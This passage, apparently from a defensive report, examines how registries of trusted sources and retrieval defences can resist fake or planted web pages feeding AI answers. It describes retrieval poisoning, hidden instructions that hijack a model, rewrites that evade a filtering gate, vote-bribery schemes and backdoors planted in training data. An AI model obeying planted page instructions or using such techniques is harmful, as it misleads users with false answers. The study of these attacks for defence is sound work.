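Both limits are above the average of 60, but some people send far more. Many people turn on a computer only shortly before they send their email, so the hourly rate matters most. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the looser limit would have interfered with 5% of legitimate users and the tighter one with 13%. Clayton (2018) points out in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that if honest senders can manage the work, it is too easy to stop the spammers. According to the technology site CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable.

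Unlike an email sender, an honest clinic applies to a registry only once, so it could tolerate a puzzle that takes a whole day. But Laurie and Clayton put the full cost of a spammer's machine at no more than $1 a day, so such a puzzle would add only about a dollar to the price of a fake. A puzzle that matched the $150 fee in the earlier example would take a clinic's computer 150 days. An attacker with a million hijacked machines could solve 10,000 day-long puzzles in about 15 minutes.

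Later proposals required more work from some senders than from others. CircleID describes a scheme by Camp and Liu that tracks each computer's record, because a machine that suddenly starts sending email has at least a 95% chance of sending spam. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring work only for messages that a filter has already flagged as suspicious. These schemes spare most honest senders, but they need a good filter or reputation system to decide who must do the work. A registry that could sort its applicants that well would have less need for proof of work.

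### Token-curated registries

Every scheme so far needs somebody to decide which applicants are fake. A token-curated registry, which the software engineer Mike Goldin proposed in 2017, leaves that decision to people who hold tokens, the registry's own digital currency. Token holders are supposed to curate carefully because a reliable list attracts more applicants, who need to buy tokens and so raise their price.

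Kosmarski and Gordiychuk (2020), in *Token-curated registry (TCR) in a scholarly journal*, describe the process, which has four steps:

1. **Apply.** A candidate buys tokens and deposits some of them.
2. **Challenge.** During a waiting period, any token holder can object by putting up a deposit too. If nobody objects, the candidate joins the list.
3. **Vote.** After a challenge, token holders vote for a limited time, such as a week.
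4. **Redistribute.** The losing side's deposit goes to the winners.

*Token Curated Registries* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a system in which votes count in proportion to tokens, and voters on the losing side also lose some of their own. Suppose the supplement portal deposits 100 tokens and a challenger matches it. The other voters hold 1,000 tokens, with 600 voting to reject the portal and 400 to accept it. The rules give half of the losing deposit to the winner of the challenge and take 10% from voters on the losing side. The portal loses its 100 tokens and the challenger gains 50. The voters who rejected the portal share the other 50 plus 40 taken from the minority. A voter with 60 tokens who rejected the portal gains 9, and one with 60 tokens who accepted it loses 6.

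These rules reward a voter for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari found that, with more than two voters, there are exactly two Nash equilibria after a challenge, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, everybody accepts the candidate, and in the other, everybody rejects it. Both are equilibria however good or bad the candidate is.

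The example shows why. Suppose each token is worth $1 and listing the portal would cut that to $0.95, because the list would become less reliable. A voter with 60 tokens would end up with these amounts:

| This voter's choice | If everybody else accepts | If everybody else rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $59.85 | $54.00 |
| Reject | $51.30 | $63.00 |

Everyone would be better off if the portal were rejected, but a voter who expects the others to accept it does better by accepting too. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari show that voters gain most from unanimous rejection if the candidate would lower the token's value, and from unanimous acceptance if it would raise it. This may help voters settle on the right answer, but Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari point out that nothing guarantees it. An attacker could use rumours or a few early public endorsements to persuade voters that everybody else will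 accept a fake.

The model also shows when a challenge can pay. Let V(0) be the token's value now and V(r) its value with the candidate on the list. The challenger holds t tokens and gains a share d of the deposit D by winning. A challenge can be worthwhile only if

V(r)/V(0) < 1 + D × d/t

In the example, D × d is 50. Somebody with 1,000 tokens therefore has no reason to challenge a site that would raise the token's value by more than 5%. For somebody with 100 tokens, the limit is 50%. A small holder can profit from challenging a very good source if voters are likely to reject it, because the deposit is worth more to the holder than the improvement to the list.

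The order of applications may matter too. If voters can reject candidates that would improve the list, a site might get onto a young registry but be rejected if it applied later, when voters have become choosier. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari assume that everybody knows exactly how good each candidate is. Voters would be unsure of this with a fabricated clinic, which gives them even more reason to guess what the others will do.

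### Who votes, and how an attacker can win

Checking a source takes work, and a token holder who leaves it to others still benefits from a better list. Wang and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism*, proposed giving new tokens to everyone who votes, so that non-voters own a shrinking share. In their simulation of 100 voters and 50 candidates, informed voters were right 85% of the time and uninformed voters 15%. When about 90% of the voters were informed, the list steadily improved, and the largest gains went to informed people who voted often. When only 10% were informed, the list stayed worthless with or without the reward.

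When a larger reward increased a voter's tokens by 5% per vote, uninformed people who frequently voted ended up richer than informed people who seldom did. These results come from simulations and a simplified mathematical analysis, not from real voters, but they suggest that paying people to vote does not produce good judgement.

Low turnout makes it cheaper to take control. If 10,000 tokens exist and holders of only 1,000 vote, an attacker who buys 1,001 from people who never vote can decide every result. The attacker might even profit, since the winning side collects other people's deposits. Even without an attack, a rich voter with no medical knowledge outweighs a doctor with a few tokens.

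An attacker may also be able to buy votes without paying for them. The computer scientist Andrew Miller devised such a bribe, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described it in 2015. In the example, the portal's owner would promise 25 tokens to a voter with 60 tokens for voting to accept, payable only if the portal is rejected. The bribe is more than the voter would lose by being in the minority. If the portal is accepted, the voter is in the majority and gains anyway. Voting to accept is better in both cases, so everybody does it and the owner owes nothing. The owner must still convince voters that the money exists, for instance by locking up about 417 tokens to cover all 1,000 votes.

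Kosmarski and Gordiychuk wanted to use a token-curated registry to choose papers for a scholarly journal. They expected some reviewers to vote at random for the rewards and others to form blocs. Their remedies include requiring a written review with each vote, publishing reviewers' names and limiting how many papers each person can review. These rules would make careless voting harder, but would also bring back much of an ordinary editor's work.

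Ito and Tanaka (2019), in *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph*, tried to choose reviewers by expertise. Each new paper cites papers already on the list, and a version of PageRank that starts from those citations picks reviewers whose papers are closely related and well cited. The system accepts the paper if enough reviewers approve. It sets their pay by comparing their verdicts across several papers, using a formula meant to make honest reports the most profitable.

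Using the citation graph reduces the power of wealth but makes the system vulnerable to citation rings. Ito and Tanaka assume that each user has exactly one paper on the list, and they say this frees the model from spam and Sybil attacks. Without that assumption, a paper mill could list a group of papers that cite one another, and the system might then select the mill's own accounts to review the mill's next paper.

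The first working token-curated registry was adChain, a list of websites for advertisers that the company MetaX launched in April 2018. Its record would be valuable because it closely resembles a registry of trusted sources, but Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari found very little evidence of how well it worked in its first months. There seems to be no later study of how many fraudulent sites it kept out or what became of the registry. Civil, a similar registry for newsrooms, failed to sell enough tokens in 2018 and closed in 2020. Its failure is better evidence of the demand for its tokens than of how well its members judged newsrooms.

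### When publishing is free and rewarded

Better evidence comes from systems that changed how hard or rewarding it was to enter, but for other reasons. One is npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages (reusable pieces of code), where anyone can publish for free. The tea.xyz project set out to reward the developers of useful open-source packages with its own tokens, and it judged usefulness partly by how many other packages depended on each one.

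People responded by publishing worthless packages that depended on one another. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 of them. Many contained a small file that linked the package to its publisher's tea.xyz account. Most didn't harm users' computers, but they cluttered the registry.

The deposit formula explains why a small reward was enough. Without a deposit, a fake is profitable whenever B exceeds c / (1 − q). If a program can publish a package for one cent, and npm removes 90% of the fakes before they earn anything, each survivor only has to earn more than ten cents. The flood shows how quickly people fabricate entries when entry is free and somebody pays for them. npm did not try a deposit, so the flood is not evidence that one would have stopped them. It is also weak evidence about careful forgeries, because the publishers did not need to pass as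 a trusted source.

The reward for being listed in a registry of medical sites is traffic and trust. Paying tokens to newly listed sites would increase that reward and might attract people who have no interest in medicine.

### When a fee replaces an identity check

Twitter, now called X, used to give a blue check mark to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. In November 2022 it began selling the mark for about $8 a month without confirming buyers' identities. Within days, somebody bought one for an account that posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter suspended sales and later restarted them with more checks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the mark misled users about which accounts were genuine.

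The price was obviously too low to deter a prankster, let alone a fraudster. But the company introduced the fee and dropped the identity check at the same time, so we can't separate their effects. A fee on top of the old check might have reduced the number of fakes. The clearest lesson is that readers still took the mark as proof of identity because it looked the same as before, even though it now showed only that someone had paid $8.

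NewsGuard later studied the 250 most popular posts that spread false or unsupported claims in the first week of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023. Accounts with a check mark had written 74% of them. X also shows paying users' posts to more people, so we can't conclude from this that people who pay are more likely to lie. A registry that sold higher scores would likewise let forgers buy a larger audience.

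### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. Two years later, the monthly total was 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

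The preprint server's author cap did not reverse the growth in submissions in its first month. Submissions rose 4.4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years.

The rules still allow many submissions. According to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit applies across all subjects and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. Five co-authors could therefore submit ten papers a month between them, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. As few as 21,076 people could have submitted all of October's papers without breaking the limit.

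A single month can't show what would have happened without the limit. Perhaps the most prolific submitters sent in fewer papers while many others, helped by AI, sent in their first or second. The total also doesn't show how many papers were bad, and a limit that only spread the work more fairly would still help moderators. The narrower conclusion for registries is that a limit per person does little against a flood of submissions from many people, or from one person using many names.

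Another arXiv rule works more like a deposit. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked AI output, such as invented references. arXiv's scientific director wants "incontrovertible evidence" before suspending anybody. That protects honest authors, but it also makes suspension unlikely for a forger who checks the references.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Abalkina welcomed the one-year arXiv ban as a measure mainly against paper mills, but pointed out that science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. A year without arXiv is a serious loss for a physicist with a reputation, but much less of one for a paper mill that can submit the next paper under another client's name.

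### Honest sites that can't pay, and attackers who can

The most obvious objection to costly entry is that it excludes poor and new sources. A hospital chain can easily afford a $3,750 deposit, but a rural clinic or a small newspaper may not be able to. Kosmarski and Gordiychuk note that scholarly journals already worsen inequality between rich and poor countries by charging €300 to €5,000 per article. A model trained only on sources that had paid would learn less about poorer places.

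A registry can waive the deposit for applicants who can't afford it. Attackers will then claim to be poor, so staff need to examine these applications more closely. If careful checking raises detection to 95%, the formula gives a necessary deposit of zero, because the fake would earn $50 on average and cost $50 to build. The registry could let applicants choose between a deposit with a quick check and a thorough check without a deposit.

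Vouching is another way to spare honest newcomers the expense. A listed hospital could recommend a local clinic and lose some of its own score if the clinic turned out to be fake. Vouching uses knowledge that the registry's staff don't have. But new sources without connections are still left out, and an attacker who controls enough listed sites can use them to vouch for more. The registry should therefore limit how many sites each member can vouch for. If one of those sites turns out to be fake, the registry should investigate the others that member recommended.

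A registry can also make each further application from the same party cost more. If the first costs $20, the second $40 and so on, an honest clinic that applies once pays $20, while an attacker who applies 100 times pays $101,000 in total. But if the attacker can pose as 100 different applicants, the total falls to $2,000. Rising costs therefore work only as well as the registry can link applications from the same party, through shared owners, payment details or templates.

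None of this deters an attacker with a large budget and no interest in profit. A state that wants to influence what chatbots say about a war may value one fake source at far more than $1,000. If a fake is worth $1 million to the state, deterring it at 80% detection would require a deposit of about $250,000, which would exclude nearly every honest applicant. At the original deposit of $187.50 and the same detection rate, the state could get 100 fakes accepted for about $100,000. Raising detection to 99% would increase that cost to about $2.4 million and give investigators thousands of detected fakes to learn from.

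Entry fees may therefore be most useful for funding review. A fee of $30 would buy half an hour of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, so 10,000 fake applications would bring in $300,000 and pay for their own review. The fee should be the same whatever the reviewer decides, because keeping rejected applicants' deposits, or sharing them among the registry's voters, creates a financial incentive to turn honest sources away.

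## How can the damage from an undetected fake source be limited?

Some fakes will pass any entry check. A system that uses the registry can limit the harm by never letting a single page decide an answer, and its operators can limit it further by finding and removing bad sources quickly. Some methods for combining pages have mathematical guarantees, but the best-studied ones assume that honest pages about the question outnumber planted ones.

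### Reading each page separately

A model normally reads all the retrieved pages together, so one planted page can affect how it treats the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, present RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each page without seeing the others. One version combines the answers in four steps:

1. It drops every answer of "I don't know".
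2. It counts how many of the remaining answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing.
3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes a final answer from the surviving keywords alone.

If each of ten pages produces an answer, the default settings keep any keyword that appears in at least two of the answers. One planted page can't add a keyword by itself, but two planted pages can if they share it. A higher threshold would stop them but would also discard more keywords from legitimate pages.

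For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote among the retrieved pages. An attacker who controls k′ of those pages cannot change the result if the leading answer among the honest pages is more than k′ votes ahead of the runner-up. In the supplement example, if the search returns three honest pages that call the combination dangerous and two planted ones that call it safe, the honest lead is three votes. That is more than the attacker's two, so the system still answers that the combination is dangerous.

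This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works. With one planted page among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but to only 26–38% of questions that needed a short written answer. The system may still answer the other questions correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. In tests with two known types of attack, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer up to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 15% with it.

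Without an attack, accuracy on short questions fell by at most 7 points. The effect on biographies was larger, because a list of keywords loses much of the detail. With one model, their quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8. Answers also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

### Finding the largest group of pages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it picks the one with the higher-ranked pages. The first model then reads the chosen pages in full, so it loses less detail than with keywords.

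The table shows how this works with five pages in ranked order, where H is an honest page and P a planted one:

| Pages 1 to 5 | Complication | Pages chosen |
|---|---|---|
| H H H P P | None | 1, 2, 3 (all honest) |
| H H H P P | The check misses that page 5 contradicts pages 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 (wins a tie with 1, 2, 5) |
| P P H H H | None | 3, 4, 5 (all honest) |
| P P H H H | Page 5 doesn't address the question | 1, 2 (both planted, wins a tie with 3, 4) |
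| H H P P P | None | 3, 4, 5 (all planted) |

The method is guaranteed to select exactly the honest pages if they are the majority and the contradiction check makes no mistakes. This assumes that honest pages never contradict one another and that every planted page contradicts every honest one. A second guarantee allows for some mistakes, but it requires that at most a fifth of the pages are planted, and it is strong only with many pages. But in simulations with ten pages, the method nearly always excluded up to about three planted pages, even when the check missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions.

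These majorities include only pages that address the question. Shen and colleagues retrieved pages through Google, and only 26% of the pages for one set of questions contained the right answer word for word. At that rate, ten results would include two or three clearly useful pages, and three planted pages could equal or outnumber them.

The researchers also compared the two methods on 500 factual questions with GPT-4o mini. They gave it ten documents and hid an instruction to give a wrong answer in one of them:

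| Method | Accuracy with no attack | Top document planted | Tenth document planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG had almost no downside here when there was no attack. It is weakest when a planted document is ranked at the top. For larger searches, Shen and colleagues use a version that repeatedly samples two of 50 documents, favouring those ranked higher. In one test with a smaller model, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the planted document was ranked first and 1% when it was ranked last. A wrongly inflated registry score therefore weakens the defence as well as the ranking.

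### When planted pages are the majority

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an adaptation of RobustRAG with five retrieved passages per question. When they planted five passages, the model endorsed the false answer in 57% of the cases they could judge on one question set and 71% on another. Questions in the second set often require facts from several passages, which the method handles badly because it reads each passage separately.

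The adaptation had mixed results even with one planted passage. On the first set, it cut the number of endorsed false answers from 42 to 20 out of 100. On the second, it kept the attacker's answer out of 15 responses but introduced it into 15 others. Some of the 15 new cases may be harmless, because the count includes responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of false answers from 42% to 55% on the first set and from 35% to 61% on the second.

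Newer methods have not removed the problem. *RAGSentinel* (2026) still assumes an honest majority and normally tests with one planted document. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates a limit on how far planted text can shift the meaning of the combined result, but a small shift can still turn "unsafe" into "safe". *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) searches again for evidence on each candidate answer, excluding the documents that suggested it. This can find honest pages that the original search missed, but it may also return planted ones.

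### Counting copies as one source

An attacker can often create a majority by copying, so a voting system should count sources that rely on the same original as one vote. For example, the twenty Pravda sites that all relied on one Belgian radio station's article should get a single vote.

Software can find close copies by comparing short phrases. Suppose two pages contain 250 different five-word phrases between them and share 150. Their overlap is 150/250 = 0.6, and the software could group pages whose overlap exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. To find translations and paraphrases, it has to compare meaning. Shared owners, templates and cited sources are also useful clues.

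Many sources are only partly independent. If n sources have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard statistical approximation gives their effective number:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twenty sites with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and 20 exact copies are worth one.

Grouping sources that share an original, so that each group gets one vote, can also hurt honest sources. If three hospitals copy their advice from the same guideline, two separately written fakes could outvote them. The system should therefore also consider the quality of each group's original source. It should take the group's claim from that original and never from a copy, which somebody may have altered.

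### Filtering pages before the model reads them

In December 2025, Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences that act during the search. Search programs often compare a question with a document by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One of the defences, RAGPart, splits every document into, say, five pieces, converts each piece separately and averages the numbers for every possible group of three, which gives ten versions of each document. The program searches all ten sets of versions and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. A phrase inserted to make the search pick a document then affects only part of the average.

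RAGMask instead hides one short stretch of a retrieved document at a time. If the document's similarity to the question drops sharply, the program removes that stretch and ranks the document again. These are the results on a set of finance questions:

| Defence | Searches that found a relevant document | Searches that returned a planted document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 95% |
| RAGPart | 60% | 14% |
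| RAGMask, strict | 66% | 7% |
| RAGMask, lenient | 73% | 28% |

The strict settings lose a good deal of honest material. More importantly, both methods look for irrelevant documents disguised as relevant ones. Neither can stop a document like the supplement portal's page, which is about the question but answers it wrongly. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

A retrieval gate filters search results before they reach the model. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested small models that score a page on fixed questions, such as whether it gives instructions to an AI or seems designed to mislead. The best one, Kev-4B, took 76 milliseconds per page.

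In one test, instructions hidden in forum pages succeeded 27.9% of the time with no defence, 13.6% after standard cleaning of the page and 5.7% with the gate added. The gate wrongly rejected 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers. A stricter threshold cut the success rate to 2.9% but wrongly rejected 27% of those harmless pages.

They also mixed 20 AI-written clickbait pages with ten genuine passages for each of 200 questions. Without the gate, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. When the gate checked only the ten highest-ranked pages, it left less than one page per question on average, and accuracy was 23%. When it checked all 30 pages before ranking, accuracy recovered to 83%. A registry's filters should run early enough for honest pages to replace the rejected ones. But the gate doesn't check facts, and clickbait is easier to recognise than a sober, well-written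 false leaflet.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences look strong because they were tested against attacks designed before the defence existed. Pathmanathan and colleagues created a new attack to test RAGPart and RAGMask, but trained it to fool the search program, not the defences. They argue that beating RAGPart would require text with unusually extreme numbers, but they did not test this. AuthRank's tests had the same limitation.

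Shen and colleagues tried one attack on their contradiction check. They planted a document that made the model give both the right and the wrong answer, which the check rarely flagged. When the document was placed first, this raised its chance of being selected from 61% to 72%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the right answer when it was also given the other pages. This is encouraging, but they tested only one attack on one model.

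Ghadamyari and Habibi gave a language model the gate's scores and let it rewrite hidden instructions up to eight times. Every page eventually got a low score, but the rewritten instructions succeeded only 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the originals. Making the instructions less obvious to the gate also made the answering model less likely to follow them. The researchers did not repeat this test with the clickbait pages, where a less obvious fake might be more convincing.

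RobustRAG's guarantee is the strongest evidence that a defense can work against attackers who adapt, because it holds whatever text they plant. But it covers only some questions and a limited number of planted pages.

### Logs, audits and comparisons

A registry can also shorten the time a fake stays listed by publishing a log of every addition, removal and change of score, with the date, the reason and the person responsible. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one and outsiders keep copies, nobody can quietly rewrite the history, because the later hashes would no longer match those copies. A hospital could watch the log for changes to its own entry and object the day somebody removed it. Outsiders could also notice that the supplement portal's score had jumped from 0.5 to 0.85. However, a log can't reveal a fake that passed the normal review.

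Random audits can limit the damage from an undetected fake source. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 medical sites are fake and the registry re-examines 100 randomly chosen sites each month. If auditors recognise every fake they see, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one in the first month. Any particular fake still has a 28% chance of surviving the whole year, so random audits should supplement the yearly review. Their main advantage is that an attacker can't plan around them. They also help the registry estimate how many fakes it contains, since finding three among 100 sites would suggest about 30 in total.

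Two independent audit teams can estimate how many fakes both have missed. If one finds 12 fakes, the other finds 10 and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 16, so about four remain. If both teams miss the same kind of careful forgery, the true number is higher.

Similarly, staff can compare registries and review every site that one accepts and another rejects or has never listed. The comparison is useful only if the registries did their own checks, unlike the universities that build their lists from Scopus.

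### Tracing a wrong answer

When a user reports a wrong answer, staff need to know which pages the model read. The system should store each page's address and either its text or a hash of the text, because an attacker may later restore the honest version. Staff can then remove pages one at a time and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes.

Removing pages one at a time to find the cause of a false answer can mislead staff in two ways. If two planted pages make the same claim, removing either one may change nothing, so staff also need to remove similar pages together. Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages that produce a false answer only in combination with a genuine one. Removing the genuine passage also makes the false answer disappear, so staff could blame a genuine source.

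Chen and colleagues compared two automatic approaches. RAGForensics uses a language model to search for the texts behind an answer that someone already suspects. In their tests with small models, it recognised 85% to 99% of the poisoned cases and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. Their own method, TRACE, doesn't require anyone to suspect an answer first and can identify the planted answer before the model responds. At a sensitive setting, it correctly identified the planted answer about 90% of the time on two question sets and at least 70% of the time on a third.

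TRACE raises too many false alarms to block answers by itself. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, the balanced setting described earlier would raise about 150 false alarms for each attack it caught. The researchers recommend it as a first screen before a closer check.

### Removing a bad source

Deleting a site from a retrieval index takes effect with the next search, but the registry still has to correct any scores that the site's links raised, and developers have to update their own copies of the list. Developers also need to look for copies of the false claim on other sites. Such copies may explain why blocking sites did so little to change Claude's answers in GDI's test. If a developer has stored records, it can also find and warn the users who received the wrong answer.

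The surest way to repair a trained model is to remove the fake source's documents and train again, which requires a record of which text came from which site. How much training must be repeated depends on when the model saw the text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% as many as its pretraining. If a bad source entered only during midtraining, a developer who had kept a copy of the model from before that stage could repeat midtraining and everything after it. If the source was in the pretraining data, the developer would have to repeat pretraining as well.

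Unlearning tries to avoid this by adjusting a finished model to behave as if it had never seen chosen documents. It needs the same records, since a developer who doesn't know which 250 documents planted a backdoor can't select them for removal. Success is also hard to confirm. A model may answer the test questions correctly but give the false answer when they are worded differently, and a backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know its trigger.

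The experiments described earlier tested a simpler remedy, further training on clean data. It weakened some planted behaviours, but others survived, and the wrong kind of clean data can strengthen a backdoor, so a developer can't assume that ordinary updates will remove the damage. Until the next full training run, it is safer to make the model search vetted pages whenever a question is about the affected subject.
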